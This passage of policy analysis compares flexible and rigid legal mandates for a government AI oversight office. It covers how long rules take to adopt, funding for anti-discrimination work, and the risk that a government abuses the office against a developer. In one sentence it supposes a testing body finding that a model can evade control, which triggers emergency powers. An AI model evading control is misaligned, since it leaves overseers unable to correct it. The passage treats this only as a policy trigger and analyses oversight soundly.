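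Under the flexible mandate, the office can ask for the records that day. The panel takes two months to advise, officials take one month to write the regulation, and parliament has two months to object, so the new rules apply after five months. If the testing body confirms that the model can evade control, the dormant power takes effect immediately, and parliament has 18 months to decide whether to make it permanent.

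Suppose the average warning is two years and the need is equally likely to arise in any month. Rules that take five months would be in time in 81% of cases, and rules that take a year in 61%. This advantage assumes that the office can find people to judge the models within five months. If that takes two years, the chance of being ready is 37% whether the rules take five months or a year. Flexible drafting speeds up only the legal work, so a government gains very little from it without also hiring.

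The flexible mandate can also harm applicants who face discrimination, because up to half the office's money can be moved away from discrimination work without a vote. Rights groups would be right to push for a higher guaranteed share. Without any guarantee, ministers could have defunded the anti-discrimination unit entirely while applicants' protections remained in the statute.

Suppose a later government wants to punish a developer for refusing a military contract. The rigid mandate would give it almost no means of doing so. Under the flexible one, it could make excessive demands for the company's records without the panel's advice. It could also appoint a friendlier panel and extend the rules to the company's main product. Parliament would be unlikely to object, because the government usually controls the majority.

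The drafters could make it harder for a government to use the office to harass a developer by fixing panel members' terms, letting scientific academies choose some of the members, and requiring the office to send the same demand to every company above the spending threshold. A government that wanted to harass one developer would then have to harass all of them, including its friends. But the office would need an exception to investigate an accident at a single company, and a hostile minister would try to abuse it, so a judge should have to approve each use.
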